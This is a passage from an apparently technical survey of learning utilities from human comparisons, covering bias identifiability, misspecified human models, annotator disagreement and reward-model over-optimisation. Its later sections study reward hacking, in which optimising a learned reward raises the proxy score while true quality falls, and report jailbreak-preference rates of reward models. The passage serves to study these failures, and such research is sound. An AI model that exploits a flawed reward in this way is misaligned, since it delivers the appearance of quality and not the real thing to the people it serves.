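Armstrong and Mindermann's case against simplicity also has a weak step, because it needs the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour to be longer than the degenerate ones, which they only conjecture. Human biases are complicated, but so is the behaviour they produce, and the sensible explanation might still be the shortest way to generate it. A similar argument would imply that we can't use simplicity to find the laws of physics, because "everything that happens was fixed at the start" also fits all the evidence. However, the argument about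 reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

In practice, we can easily rule out the reversed explanation by assuming that people usually try to pick the better option. CrowdBT, a model for crowdsourced comparisons, depends on a similar assumption. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the model as estimating how likely each evaluator is to agree with the true preference. The predictions stay the same if we reverse the utilities and swap each evaluator's probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing, so the analyst has to assume that most evaluators are honest. That assumption doesn't help us determine the size of the pull towards warmth, because the person is trying to choose well whether the pull is 0 or 0.25.

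Some models include the bias explicitly. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) lists two that extend the Bradley-Terry model, Factor-BT from 2019 and BARP from 2024. The 2026 work on fairness models evaluators who favour one group of candidates, such as men in a hiring decision. In a simple version, each evaluator adds a personal bonus to every man's score. The analyst can learn from the answers which evaluators favour men more than others do, but not the average bonus, because raising every evaluator's bonus by 0.3 and lowering every man's true score by 0.3 changes no prediction. To rank the men against the women, the analyst must assume something about the average, such as that it is zero, and that assumption is wrong if all evaluators share the prejudice.

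An experiment can replace some of these assumptions. If the inviting display causes the pull towards warmth, the learned optimum will return to 20° when the analyst covers the display and repeats the comparisons. The difference between the two fitted curves then measures the bias. This works for features the analyst can change without changing the option itself. It can't show whether a preference for long answers is a mistake, because that depends on what the utility should measure.

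Response times and looking times might help with hidden differences. Xing reanalysed 31,854 comparisons in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the true gaps. A single answer carried almost no information about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits), but the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. Each extra second spent looking at one bar went with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step of real quality. However, people may also look longer at a bar they have already decided to choose. Response times are easy to record, but the differences in this experiment were visible. A reader who overlooks an error in a text may respond just as they would to a true tie, so the experiment doesn't show that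 response times can separate hidden differences from close ones.

### How accurate does the model of the person need to be?

If no model of human error is perfect, it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct utility. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studied this for rewards inferred from demonstrations, in which people perform a task instead of comparing options. The paper measured the error in the human model by the KL divergence between the person's actual choices and the choices the model predicts.

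Hong and colleagues first prove that when actions can vary continuously, then for any dataset and any model of the person, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error in the reward's parameters exceeds half its largest possible value. They prove this by constructing a person whose behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset. They consider such a person unlikely, because real biases affect similar actions in similar ways.

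A second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that the logarithm of each choice probability is strongly concave in the reward's parameters, with a constant c. Roughly, this means that once raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence. For a small bias, the KL divergence grows with the square of the bias, so the error in the parameters grows at most in proportion to the bias, like the displacement g/H. The constant c plays a similar role to the curvature. If people's choices barely change with the reward, c is small and the guarantee is weak.

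The researchers tested this in small grid mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They simulated people who underestimated the risk of slipping, cared too much about immediate rewards, misjudged the engines or were still learning the game. In each case, small errors in the assumed model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also had ten people play Lunar Lander. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward improved as the assumed model came closer to a policy trained to imitate them.

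These results are encouraging, but they don't address the argument about separating bias from utility, because Hong and colleagues assume that the correct human model would identify a unique reward. Each experiment also had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad, so there were few ways to mistake a bias for a preference. The researchers measured errors in the reward rather than regret, because a small error in the reward can cause a large loss in an unfavourable environment.

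Assuming the wrong kind of error can reduce accuracy more than the errors themselves do. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inferring a simulated person's rewards using the correct model of her irrationality with inferring them by always assuming random noise. The wrong assumption reduced accuracy far more than the type of irrationality did. In one maze, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. An analyst who assumes that she sees the whole maze concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

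## What if the noise differs between options, or people disagree?

The probit and Bradley-Terry formulas assume that every option is equally hard to judge and that all the answers come from one utility function. If either assumption fails, the fitted utility can peak at the wrong option even when no single judgement is biased, and more answers of the same kind won't correct it.

### When one option is harder to judge

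Suppose option A has utility 2 and option B has utility 1.5. A is an unusual design, and impressions of it vary with a standard deviation of 3. Impressions of B, and of some plain reference options with utility 0, vary with a standard deviation of 1. With a separate noise level for each option, the probit formula gives:

- A beats a reference option with probability Φ(2/√10) = 0.74.
- B beats a reference option with probability Φ(1.5/√2) = 0.86.
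- A beats B with probability Φ(0.5/√10) = 0.56.

An analyst who assumes σ = 1 for every option and collects only comparisons with the references will estimate A's utility at 0.89 and B's at 1.5. The learned maximiser is B, with a regret of 0.5. The extra noise moves all of A's probabilities towards one half, and an equal-noise model can fit them only with a smaller utility gap. If A were worse than the references, the same noise would make it look better than it is.

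Direct comparisons between A and B still favour A, because Gaussian errors are symmetric and the better option wins more than half the time however unequal the noise. But a Bradley-Terry fit combines the results from all pairs. With one reference option and 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins about 129.9 times and B about 129.3, and the fit ranks A barely ahead. With two reference options, A wins about 204 times and B about 215, and the fit ranks B first.

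The simplest remedy is to compare the finalists directly and trust the majority. Here the usual test would take about 490 answers. The analyst could also estimate each option's noise, but this requires more than one reference. A would beat the first reference 74% of the time whether A's utility is 0.89 with noise 1 or 2 with noise 3. A second reference with utility −2 would distinguish these cases, because A would beat it 98% of the time in the first and 90% in the second.

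The spread in impressions of A may come from one person's changing mind or from differences between people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) treat both as *hidden context* in *Distributional Preference Learning*, meaning anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the fitted model. In their simulation, the options are numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its number, a. From 0.8 upwards, the utility is 2a or 0 with equal probability, so the average is still a and the best option on average is 1. Against random opponents, an option just below 0.8 wins about 90% of the time, while option 1 wins only 55%. The fitted utilities followed these win rates closely, so the learned maximiser is just below 0.8, with a regret of 0.2.

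### Why a Bradley-Terry fit counts wins

The equations that define the fit make it follow win rates. Let r_i be the fitted score of option i, w_ij the number of times i beat j, n_ij the number of comparisons between them, and P_ij the fitted probability that i beats j.

1. The log-likelihood is the sum of w_ij ln P_ij over all winners i and losers j.
2. Raising r_i changes the log-likelihood at a rate of Σ_j (w_ij − n_ij P_ij). At the best fit this rate is zero, so the predicted total wins of every option equal its actual total wins.
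3. Suppose every pair has the same number of comparisons, n. The predicted total for option i is then n Σ_j P_ij. An option with a higher score has a better predicted record against every third option, and it also wins more than half of its predicted comparisons with the lower-scored one.
4. The fit therefore ranks the options by their total wins.

Voting theorists call this ranking the *Borda count*. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit produces the same ranking for any hidden context, if people compare all pairs equally often and the model can give each option its own score. The probit fit doesn't follow total wins exactly, because it weights each pair's surplus of wins by an amount that depends on the fitted gap.

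Now suppose that 51% of people rank three options A, B, C, the other 49% rank them B, C, A, and everyone answers without error. A majority prefers A to each rival. But with 100 comparisons of each pair, B wins 149 times in total, A 102 and C 49, so the fit puts B first.

| Pair | Actual share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 33% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

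The fitted model matches the total wins but mispredicts the win rates for all three pairs. It predicts that B beats A two times in three, when B actually loses to A slightly more often than it wins.

In effect, each person contributes an option's percentile in their own ranking, and the fit ranks options by the average percentile. B does well because everyone places it first or second. The 51% can exploit this by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. The totals then become 102 for A, 98 for B and 100 for C, so A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who supply comparisons for training AI systems have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

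### The winner depends on which pairs people compare

When the numbers of comparisons are unequal, each option's predicted number of wins still matches its actual number, but the order of the scores can change. The people are the same throughout the table, and only the questions change.

| Comparisons of A and B | Comparisons of A and C | Comparisons of B and C | Fitted winner |
|---|---|---|---|
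| 100 | 100 | 100 | B |
| 100 | 100 | 2 | A |
| 3,000 | 100 | 100 | A |

The choice of options matters in the same way. Suppose 70% of people rank A, B, C and 30% rank B, C, A. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 140 of its 200 comparisons and B wins 130, so A comes first. If the analyst adds a near copy of C that everyone ranks just below it, A wins 210 of 300 and B wins 230. Nobody has changed their mind about A or B, but everyone prefers B to the copy, while only 70% prefer A to it. With ten options like C, B would come first even if 90% of people ranked A first.

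Xing describes this effect in general. When all the probabilities are close to one half, the fitted scores minimize the squared error between their gaps and the observed log odds, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. The fit therefore converges to scores that depend on which questions people were asked as well as on their values.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses a similar calculation but weights all pairs equally. Its scores have a clear meaning even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, and they don't depend on how often each pair was compared. They still depend on which options are in the study, and B would still rank first in the 51–49 example.

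### When is a wrong link harmless?

Unequal noise and disagreement both break the assumption that the probability of each answer depends only on the utility gap between the two options. If that assumption holds and only the shape of the link function is wrong, the learned optimum is often still correct. Suppose the true probability of preferring x to y is F(u(x) − u(y)) for some increasing, symmetric curve F. If every pair is compared equally often, better options win more often whatever F is, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks them correctly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for errors that are independent and have the same distribution for every option, under mild conditions on that distribution.

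This also covers people who share a utility function but differ in how carefully they judge. In the experiment with rotated bars that Xing reanalysed, the slope of the choice curve ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across the 25 participants. If everyone is equally likely to judge each pair, the pooled link is an average of such curves, but if careful people judge some pairs and careless people judge others, the noise differs between pairs and the guarantee no longer applies.

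Unequal numbers of comparisons can also make a wrong link function harmful. Suppose an analyst compares option A (utility 2) directly with a reference at 0, but connects option B (utility 1.8) to that reference through an intermediate option at 0.9. One answer in ten is a slip, but the analyst fits a pure probit with √2σ = 1. The slips shrink the estimate of A's single large gap to 1.18 and of B's two smaller gaps to 0.68 each, so B's estimated utility is 1.37 and B ranks first. The three compared pairs form no loops, so the wrong model fits them perfectly.

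Economists studied a related case in the 1980s, in which the utility is a weighted sum of features. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, gave conditions under which a fit with the wrong error distribution still finds the correct weights, apart from a common factor. Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan extended the result in 1989 to a broad class of convex losses. The argument for comparisons is short:

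1. Let d be the list of feature differences between two options and w the true weights. The answer depends on d only through the utility gap, w·d.
2. Suppose that among pairs with the same utility gap, the average of each feature difference is proportional to that gap. This is true if the differences are jointly Gaussian. For any other weights v, the average of v·d among those pairs is then c times the gap, for some constant c.
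3. The probit and logistic losses are convex, so replacing v·d by its average can't increase the expected loss.
4. The weights c·w therefore fit at least as well as v, and the best fit is a multiple of w. For an increasing link the multiple is positive, so the maximiser is correct.

Step 2 is a strong condition. In the room example, the features are x and x², and the condition holds if each pair has a mirror image on the other side of the true peak with the same gap. Earlier, the analyst used 18° against 20° and 20° against 26°, and ignoring the lapses moved the learned peak to 20.9°. Adding the mirror images, 20° against 22° and 14° against 20°, would have kept it at 20°. But the analyst needs to know roughly where the peak is to choose such pairs.

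The alternative is to learn the link from the data. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) replaces the logistic curve with whichever non-decreasing curve fits best, and keeps one score per option. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, does this for language models trained under a KL limit. Such training needs the relative sizes of the utility gaps as well as their order. With enough varied triples, an unknown link can't stretch some gaps more than others, because the gap between x and w must equal the gap between x and y plus the gap between y and w. Only a uniform rescaling of all gaps preserves these sums, and the KL limit makes that scale irrelevant.

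Kallus tested this in 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 comparisons each. He started with a logistic link and gradually flattened its middle, until a gap that had produced 88% correct answers produced only 51%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) did steadily worse as the middle flattened. DPO is a common method that assumes a logistic link and trains the system on comparisons without a separate reward model. Kallus's best method, which keeps re-estimating the link during training, earned the highest reward at every setting. A small test on a language model with 600 million parameters showed a similar pattern, but he ran it only four times, and his methods that re-estimate the link were less stable there.

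These methods still need a single link for all pairs. If the noise varies freely between pairs and only the majority is reliable, the answers show which option is better but generally not by how much. In the 51–49 example, no increasing link fits. A would need a higher utility than B to win 51% of their comparisons, which would give A a larger lead over C than B has. Since B always beats C, A would have to as well, and in the example it doesn't.

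### Is B the wrong answer?

B is wrong by a majority standard, because 51% of people prefer A to B. Whether B is wrong by an average-utility standard depends on how strongly people feel. The two populations below have the same rankings.

| Population | Utilities of A, B, C for the 51% | Utilities of A, B, C for the 49% | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
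| Second | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

In the first population, the majority barely minds getting B, while the minority would hate A. In the second, the majority cares far more than the minority does. If everyone answers exactly according to their ranking, the two populations produce identical comparisons, so no method can pick the option with the higher average utility in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general.

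Their example of the harm is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 0.1 for 80% of users and raises it by 2 for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 0.32, but a model trained on the comparisons learns to leave the grant out.

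The majority standard has advantages too. It doesn't need a common unit of utility across people, which averaging requires and comparisons don't provide. Near copies of C also can't change which option beats every rival. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. B's score overstates the case for it under either standard, but an organisation that wants an option nobody ranks last could reasonably choose B.

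Numerical ratings would help, because a least-squares fit to them converges to the average utility. This only works if people use the rating scale in the same way, which they often don't.

### How much average utility can disagreement cost?

Noise in the answers can make the two populations distinguishable. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and answers by a personal Bradley-Terry model, in which β = 1/s measures how closely answers follow utility. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) With β = 5, A beats B in 64% of comparisons in the second population but only 32% in the first, because the majority there barely cares and often picks B by chance.

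The information is incomplete because the logistic curve is nonlinear, so someone who cares ten times as much about a choice doesn't shift the vote ten times as far. Suppose 20% of people give option A a utility of 1 and every other option 0, while the other 80% give A 0 and every other option 0.1. With β = 5, every pair splits almost exactly 50–50. A's average utility is 0.20 and every other option's is 0.08, but the answers barely reflect this difference.

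Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by *distortion*, the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of what a method chooses, in the worst possible population and with unlimited comparisons. If each person answers only one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. A Bradley-Terry fit with no KL limit has a distortion of at most D², and for large β its distortion is at least about β, roughly twice D.

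| β | Correct answers at the largest possible gap | Best possible guarantee (D) | Upper bound for Bradley-Terry (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees are better when people answer less reliably, because the logistic curve is then almost straight over the whole range of utility gaps, so vote shares nearly measure average utility. But the table assumes unlimited answers, and in practice more answers are needed when each one is less reliable.

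*Nash learning* achieves D exactly. It looks for a system whose outputs win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against any other system within the KL limit, and it does this without fitting a utility. Its guarantee is better for the worst population, but it can do worse than the Bradley-Terry fit in others. In the 51–49 example with error-free answers, it would choose A, which would give an average of 0.51 in the first population above, while the Bradley-Terry fit gives 0.95.

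A KL limit leaves Nash learning's guarantee unchanged, but it can make the distortion of reinforcement learning from human feedback grow exponentially with β. The reason is again the choice of pairs. A version with β = 5 has three possible responses, A, B and C:

| Group | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |

People prefer A to B 71% of the time, and A's average utility is 0.19, compared with 0.03 for B. But A beats C in 3.2% of comparisons and B beats C in 3.6%, so if nearly all the comparisons involve C, the reward model scores B above A. This normally wouldn't matter, because C is best and scores highest. If the starting system almost never produces C, however, the KL limit prevents training from making C common, and training moves the system towards B.

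This failure occurs only if direct comparisons of A with B are rare, fewer than about one for every 109 comparisons of either with C. Developers often have people compare responses that the starting system produced, so a response the system almost never writes would seldom appear. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be in that case. They also prove that if the two options in a pair are chosen together rather than independently, the distortion has no upper limit for any given β. They consider this a concern for Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

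### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of utilities for each option instead of a single number. One version estimates a mean and a standard deviation for every response, using the probit formula with separate noise levels. They tested it on HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The estimated means explained 89% of the variation in utility when the researchers trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77% for harmlessness alone and 53% for the two combined. The drop showed that the combined data mixed different criteria, even though the training data did not label which question the annotators were answering.

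They then used the spread to make the reward model more cautious, scoring each response at the 1st percentile of its distribution. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Identifies the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
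| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, both, scored at the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, both, scored at the 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |

A second version, which gives each response a probability for each of several utility levels, reduced the first figure to 13.4% when used with the cautious score. Without that score, both versions were more vulnerable than the ordinary model, so the improvement came from the cautious score.

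Caution makes sense when one group of annotators finds a response helpful and another finds it harmful, because such a response is a bad risk. It makes less sense when the spread comes from responses being hard to judge. In the first example of unequal noise, the 1st percentile is about −5.0 for A and −0.8 for B, so a cautious analyst would choose B even after estimating both means correctly. But if the noise is only in people's impressions, A is still better by 0.5.

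## What happens when a learned reward model is optimised hard?

A language model can write too many different responses to a prompt for anyone to score them all and pick the best. Developers instead use best-of-N sampling, or training under a KL penalty, to move the system gradually towards the responses with the highest fitted reward. True quality usually rises at first, but with further optimisation it often falls while the fitted reward keeps rising. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

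### Two ways to approach the learned maximiser

In KL-penalised training, developers look for the distribution of responses π that maximises

(average of r under π) − β × KL(π, π₀),

where r is the fitted reward, π₀ is the starting system's distribution and β is the strength of the penalty. Two steps give the solution.

1. KL(π, π₀) is the average of ln(π/π₀) under π. The objective therefore equals −β times the average of ln(π / (π₀ exp(r/β))).
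2. Dividing π₀ exp(r/β) by its total, Z, turns it into a probability distribution, π\*. The objective becomes β ln Z − β × KL(π, π\*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is π = π\*.

This gives the formula used earlier for two responses:

π ∝ π₀ exp(r/β).

The system barely changes when β is large. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest fitted reward among those the starting system can produce.

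In best-of-N sampling, a larger N means stronger optimisation. The usual formula for the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.6 for N = 4, 3.6 for N = 100 and 8.0 for N = 8,192. If the fitted rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the best of 100 responses has an average reward 2.5 above the starting average. KL-penalised training with the same divergence gains √(2 × 3.6), or 2.7, and doubling that gain takes four times the divergence.

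### Why true utility can rise and then fall

The thermostat with the inviting display is a small example of this effect. The person's true utility peaks at 20°, but the fitted utility peaks at 21°. Suppose a controller starts by picking settings at random from a bell curve centred on 16° with a standard deviation of 2°, and developers then train it on the fitted utility. The table gives each utility relative to its own peak.

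| β | KL divergence | Average setting | Average fitted utility | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 16.0° | −3.63 | −2.50 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 18.5° | −1.03 | −0.53 |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 20.0° | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 20.5° | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| 0.01 | 4.9 | 21.0° | −0.01 | −0.12 |

Below 20°, true and learned utility both rise with temperature, so training helps. Between 20° and the learned optimum, only the learned utility rises, so further training lowers the average true utility towards −0.125, the loss that the displacement formula gives for the learned optimum.

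The formula for π implies that, as 1/β increases, average true utility changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true utility and fitted reward among the responses the system *currently* produces. Training therefore helps as long as higher-scoring responses in that set tend to be better. It starts to do harm when the covariance turns negative, even if the reward model ranks the starting system's responses very well.

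### The curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this rise and fall systematically in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, which they called the *gold reward*. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses without errors. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and called the smaller models' scores the *proxy reward*. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both rewards.

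The gold reward rose and then fell with both methods. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, it closely followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-N,
- d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy. In the first formula the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The researchers chose this formula from data with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

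Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but reached its peak gold reward at almost the same divergence as a smaller one. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

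Independent Gaussian error can't explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy is the gold reward plus such error, selecting for a high proxy score raises the gold reward by less than the proxy predicts, but still raises it. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors have a different distribution or something other than independent noise causes the fall.

Later studies found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape of the curve. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that over-optimisation persists across reinforcement learning,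 DPO and best-of-N.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall in true quality as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-N. This can't be true for every imperfect reward model, since independent Gaussian errors never produce a fall. Whether quality falls must depend on how the errors are related to true quality.

### How much do more comparisons help?

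Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons, M. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the highest achievable gold reward grows roughly as √log M.

Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding data by adding prompts, so a larger M also means more varied training prompts. They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, trying values of N up to 8,192 and recording the highest average gold reward.

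In the noisy version of the experiment, drawing each label from the Bradley-Terry model reversed 33.6% of the labels. The table shows how much of the variation in best-of-N's peak gain each formula explains (R²).

| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, error-free | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

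With error-free labels, √log M also fitted the larger proxies well (0.989 and 0.972) and significantly better than log M did. Replacing best-of-N with the distribution π₀ exp(r/β), approximated by reweighting the 8,192 responses, gave similar results.

The trend persisted with noisy labels, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. For the 0.6-billion proxy, log M fitted slightly better, though the two formulas were statistically indistinguishable with or without noise. The researchers report no results with noisy labels for the 4-billion proxy.

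Both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns, but their predictions differ beyond the data. Repeating the improvement that came from increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would take a total of 150 million comparisons if the gain follows log M, and about 1.2 billion if it follows √log M.

The square root comes from a theorem about a simplified problem. The possible responses have independent Gaussian utilities with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of them are relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain over the starting system is at most

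σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit, σ√(2K), is the gain calculated earlier for Gaussian rewards. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Developers know nothing about the rest, so they can't expect to beat the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of n Gaussian draws is at most σ√(2 ln n) above the average.

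Aouad and colleagues also describe a method that comes within a constant factor of this limit. It takes about √(2M) responses, compares every pair once and scores each response by its share of wins. Each response takes part in many comparisons, so Bradley-Terry noise largely averages out. The noise lowers the guaranteed gain by a constant factor that depends on the noise, but the gain still grows as √log M. The theorem also suggests that the divergence allowed in optimisation should grow with log M, so a tenfold increase in data justifies raising K by at most about 2.3.

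In this theory, the gold reward levels off but never falls, because the proxy is the posterior mean of each response's utility. Its predictions are therefore right on average even for the responses that optimisation selects, as with the correct prior in the example of 100 options. When gold reward falls in practice, the reward model must be scoring some responses higher than a correct posterior would.

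The experiment tests random error well, with about as many wrong labels as the noisiest human data described earlier. But the labels came from the gold model, and their noise had exactly the form that the training loss assumed. They contained no human position bias, fatigue or disagreement, so the results don't show whether more comparisons would help if the answers were systematically wrong. The peak gains are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the gold reward to find the best N. Developers who rely on human judges would have to estimate the best N from a limited number of new judgements.

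### Errors among the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work out which of a reward model's errors matter most under optimisation. They rank each response from 0 to 1 according to the share of the starting system's responses that it beats. They assume that the proxy scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1, though possibly in the wrong order. If f⁻¹(u) is the true rank of a response with proxy score u, the trained system beats the starting one with probability

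∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1)).

This is an average of true ranks in which a response with proxy score u has weight exp(u/β). With β = 0.1, the top score has about 22,000 times the weight of the bottom one. The KL divergence depends only on β, so using the same β to compare different errors keeps the strength of optimisation the same.

The table applies it to two flawed reward models. One reverses the order of the best tenth of responses and ranks the rest correctly. The other ranks the best tenth correctly and reverses the order of the rest.

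| β | KL divergence | Win rate, no errors | Best tenth reversed | Other nine tenths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 66% | 66% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 90% | 89% | 64% |
| 0.04 | 2.2 | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 99% | 91% | 99% |

The first model misranks only 1% of random pairs and the second misranks 81%, but the second is much better under the strongest optimisation in the table, which has the same divergence as best-of-100. The first model's win rate rises and then falls, like the curves Gao and colleagues measured.

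Errors in ranking poor responses matter little only when optimisation is strong enough that the trained system avoids those responses. At β = 0.5, the system still produces many mediocre responses, and training it with the reward model that misranks them leaves it worse than the starting system. The theorem also assumes that equally good responses always get the same proxy score, so it doesn't cover a reward model that scores the longer of two equally good responses higher.

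Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with *rubrics*, lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for grading a response. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by comparing two responses that the rubric should tell apart. The researchers varied the quality of those responses and trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on the resulting scores. The table shows how often the trained model's answers to medical questions beat those of a stronger version of the same model. It also shows how often the rubrics matched GPT-4.1's own preferences on pairs of strong and weak responses, with ties counted as errors.

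| Rubric refined with | Win rate, medical questions | Agreement, strong responses | Agreement, weak responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No responses | 21.7% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The second and third rows provide the clearest test. Great pairs improved agreement more than good pairs did on strong responses and less on weak ones, yet they led to the higher win rate. The same was true for general and financial questions. In longer training runs on medical and financial questions, performance peaked early and declined rapidly with the initial rubrics and with those refined using a single pair. With several diverse great pairs, it declined much later.

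The last two rows fit the theory less well, since diverse pairs raised the win rate even though agreement on strong responses fell slightly. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, a deliberate choice that makes the training and test preferences the same. Like the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, this one therefore does not test human bias.

### Errors with heavy tails

The rankings in that theorem run from 0 to 1, so the errors are bounded. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) let the proxy reward equal the true utility plus an error of any size, and show that the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds t eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential, as t⁻³ does. Gaussian errors are light-tailed.

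With heavy-tailed errors, a system can earn a huge proxy reward while hardly changing. Suppose the starting system's responses score above t with probability t⁻³, and training raises that probability to 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to the average proxy reward. For t = 1,000, the trained system produces such responses 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the starting system is only 0.15. For t = 100,000, the divergence falls to 0.002. If the rewards followed a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a divergence of 50. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some system has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small divergence. If true utility is light-tailed, such a system is on average hardly better than the starting one, so a KL penalty can't rule out this failure.

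They prove a similar result for selecting only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail than utility does, the selected responses become no better than average as the threshold rises. Limiting the scores to a fixed range removes the problem for KL-penalised training. It doesn't help best-of-N if the limited scores keep the same order, because the same response still has the highest score.

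If the error and the utility are light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. Without independence, this can fail. In one of the paper's examples, true utility is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation 2 to the scores of responses within one standard deviation of the average. Although the error averages zero at every level of utility, a very high score is more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large positive error than from an excellent response. The average utility is 0.74 for responses scoring above 1, but only 0.32 for those scoring above 4.

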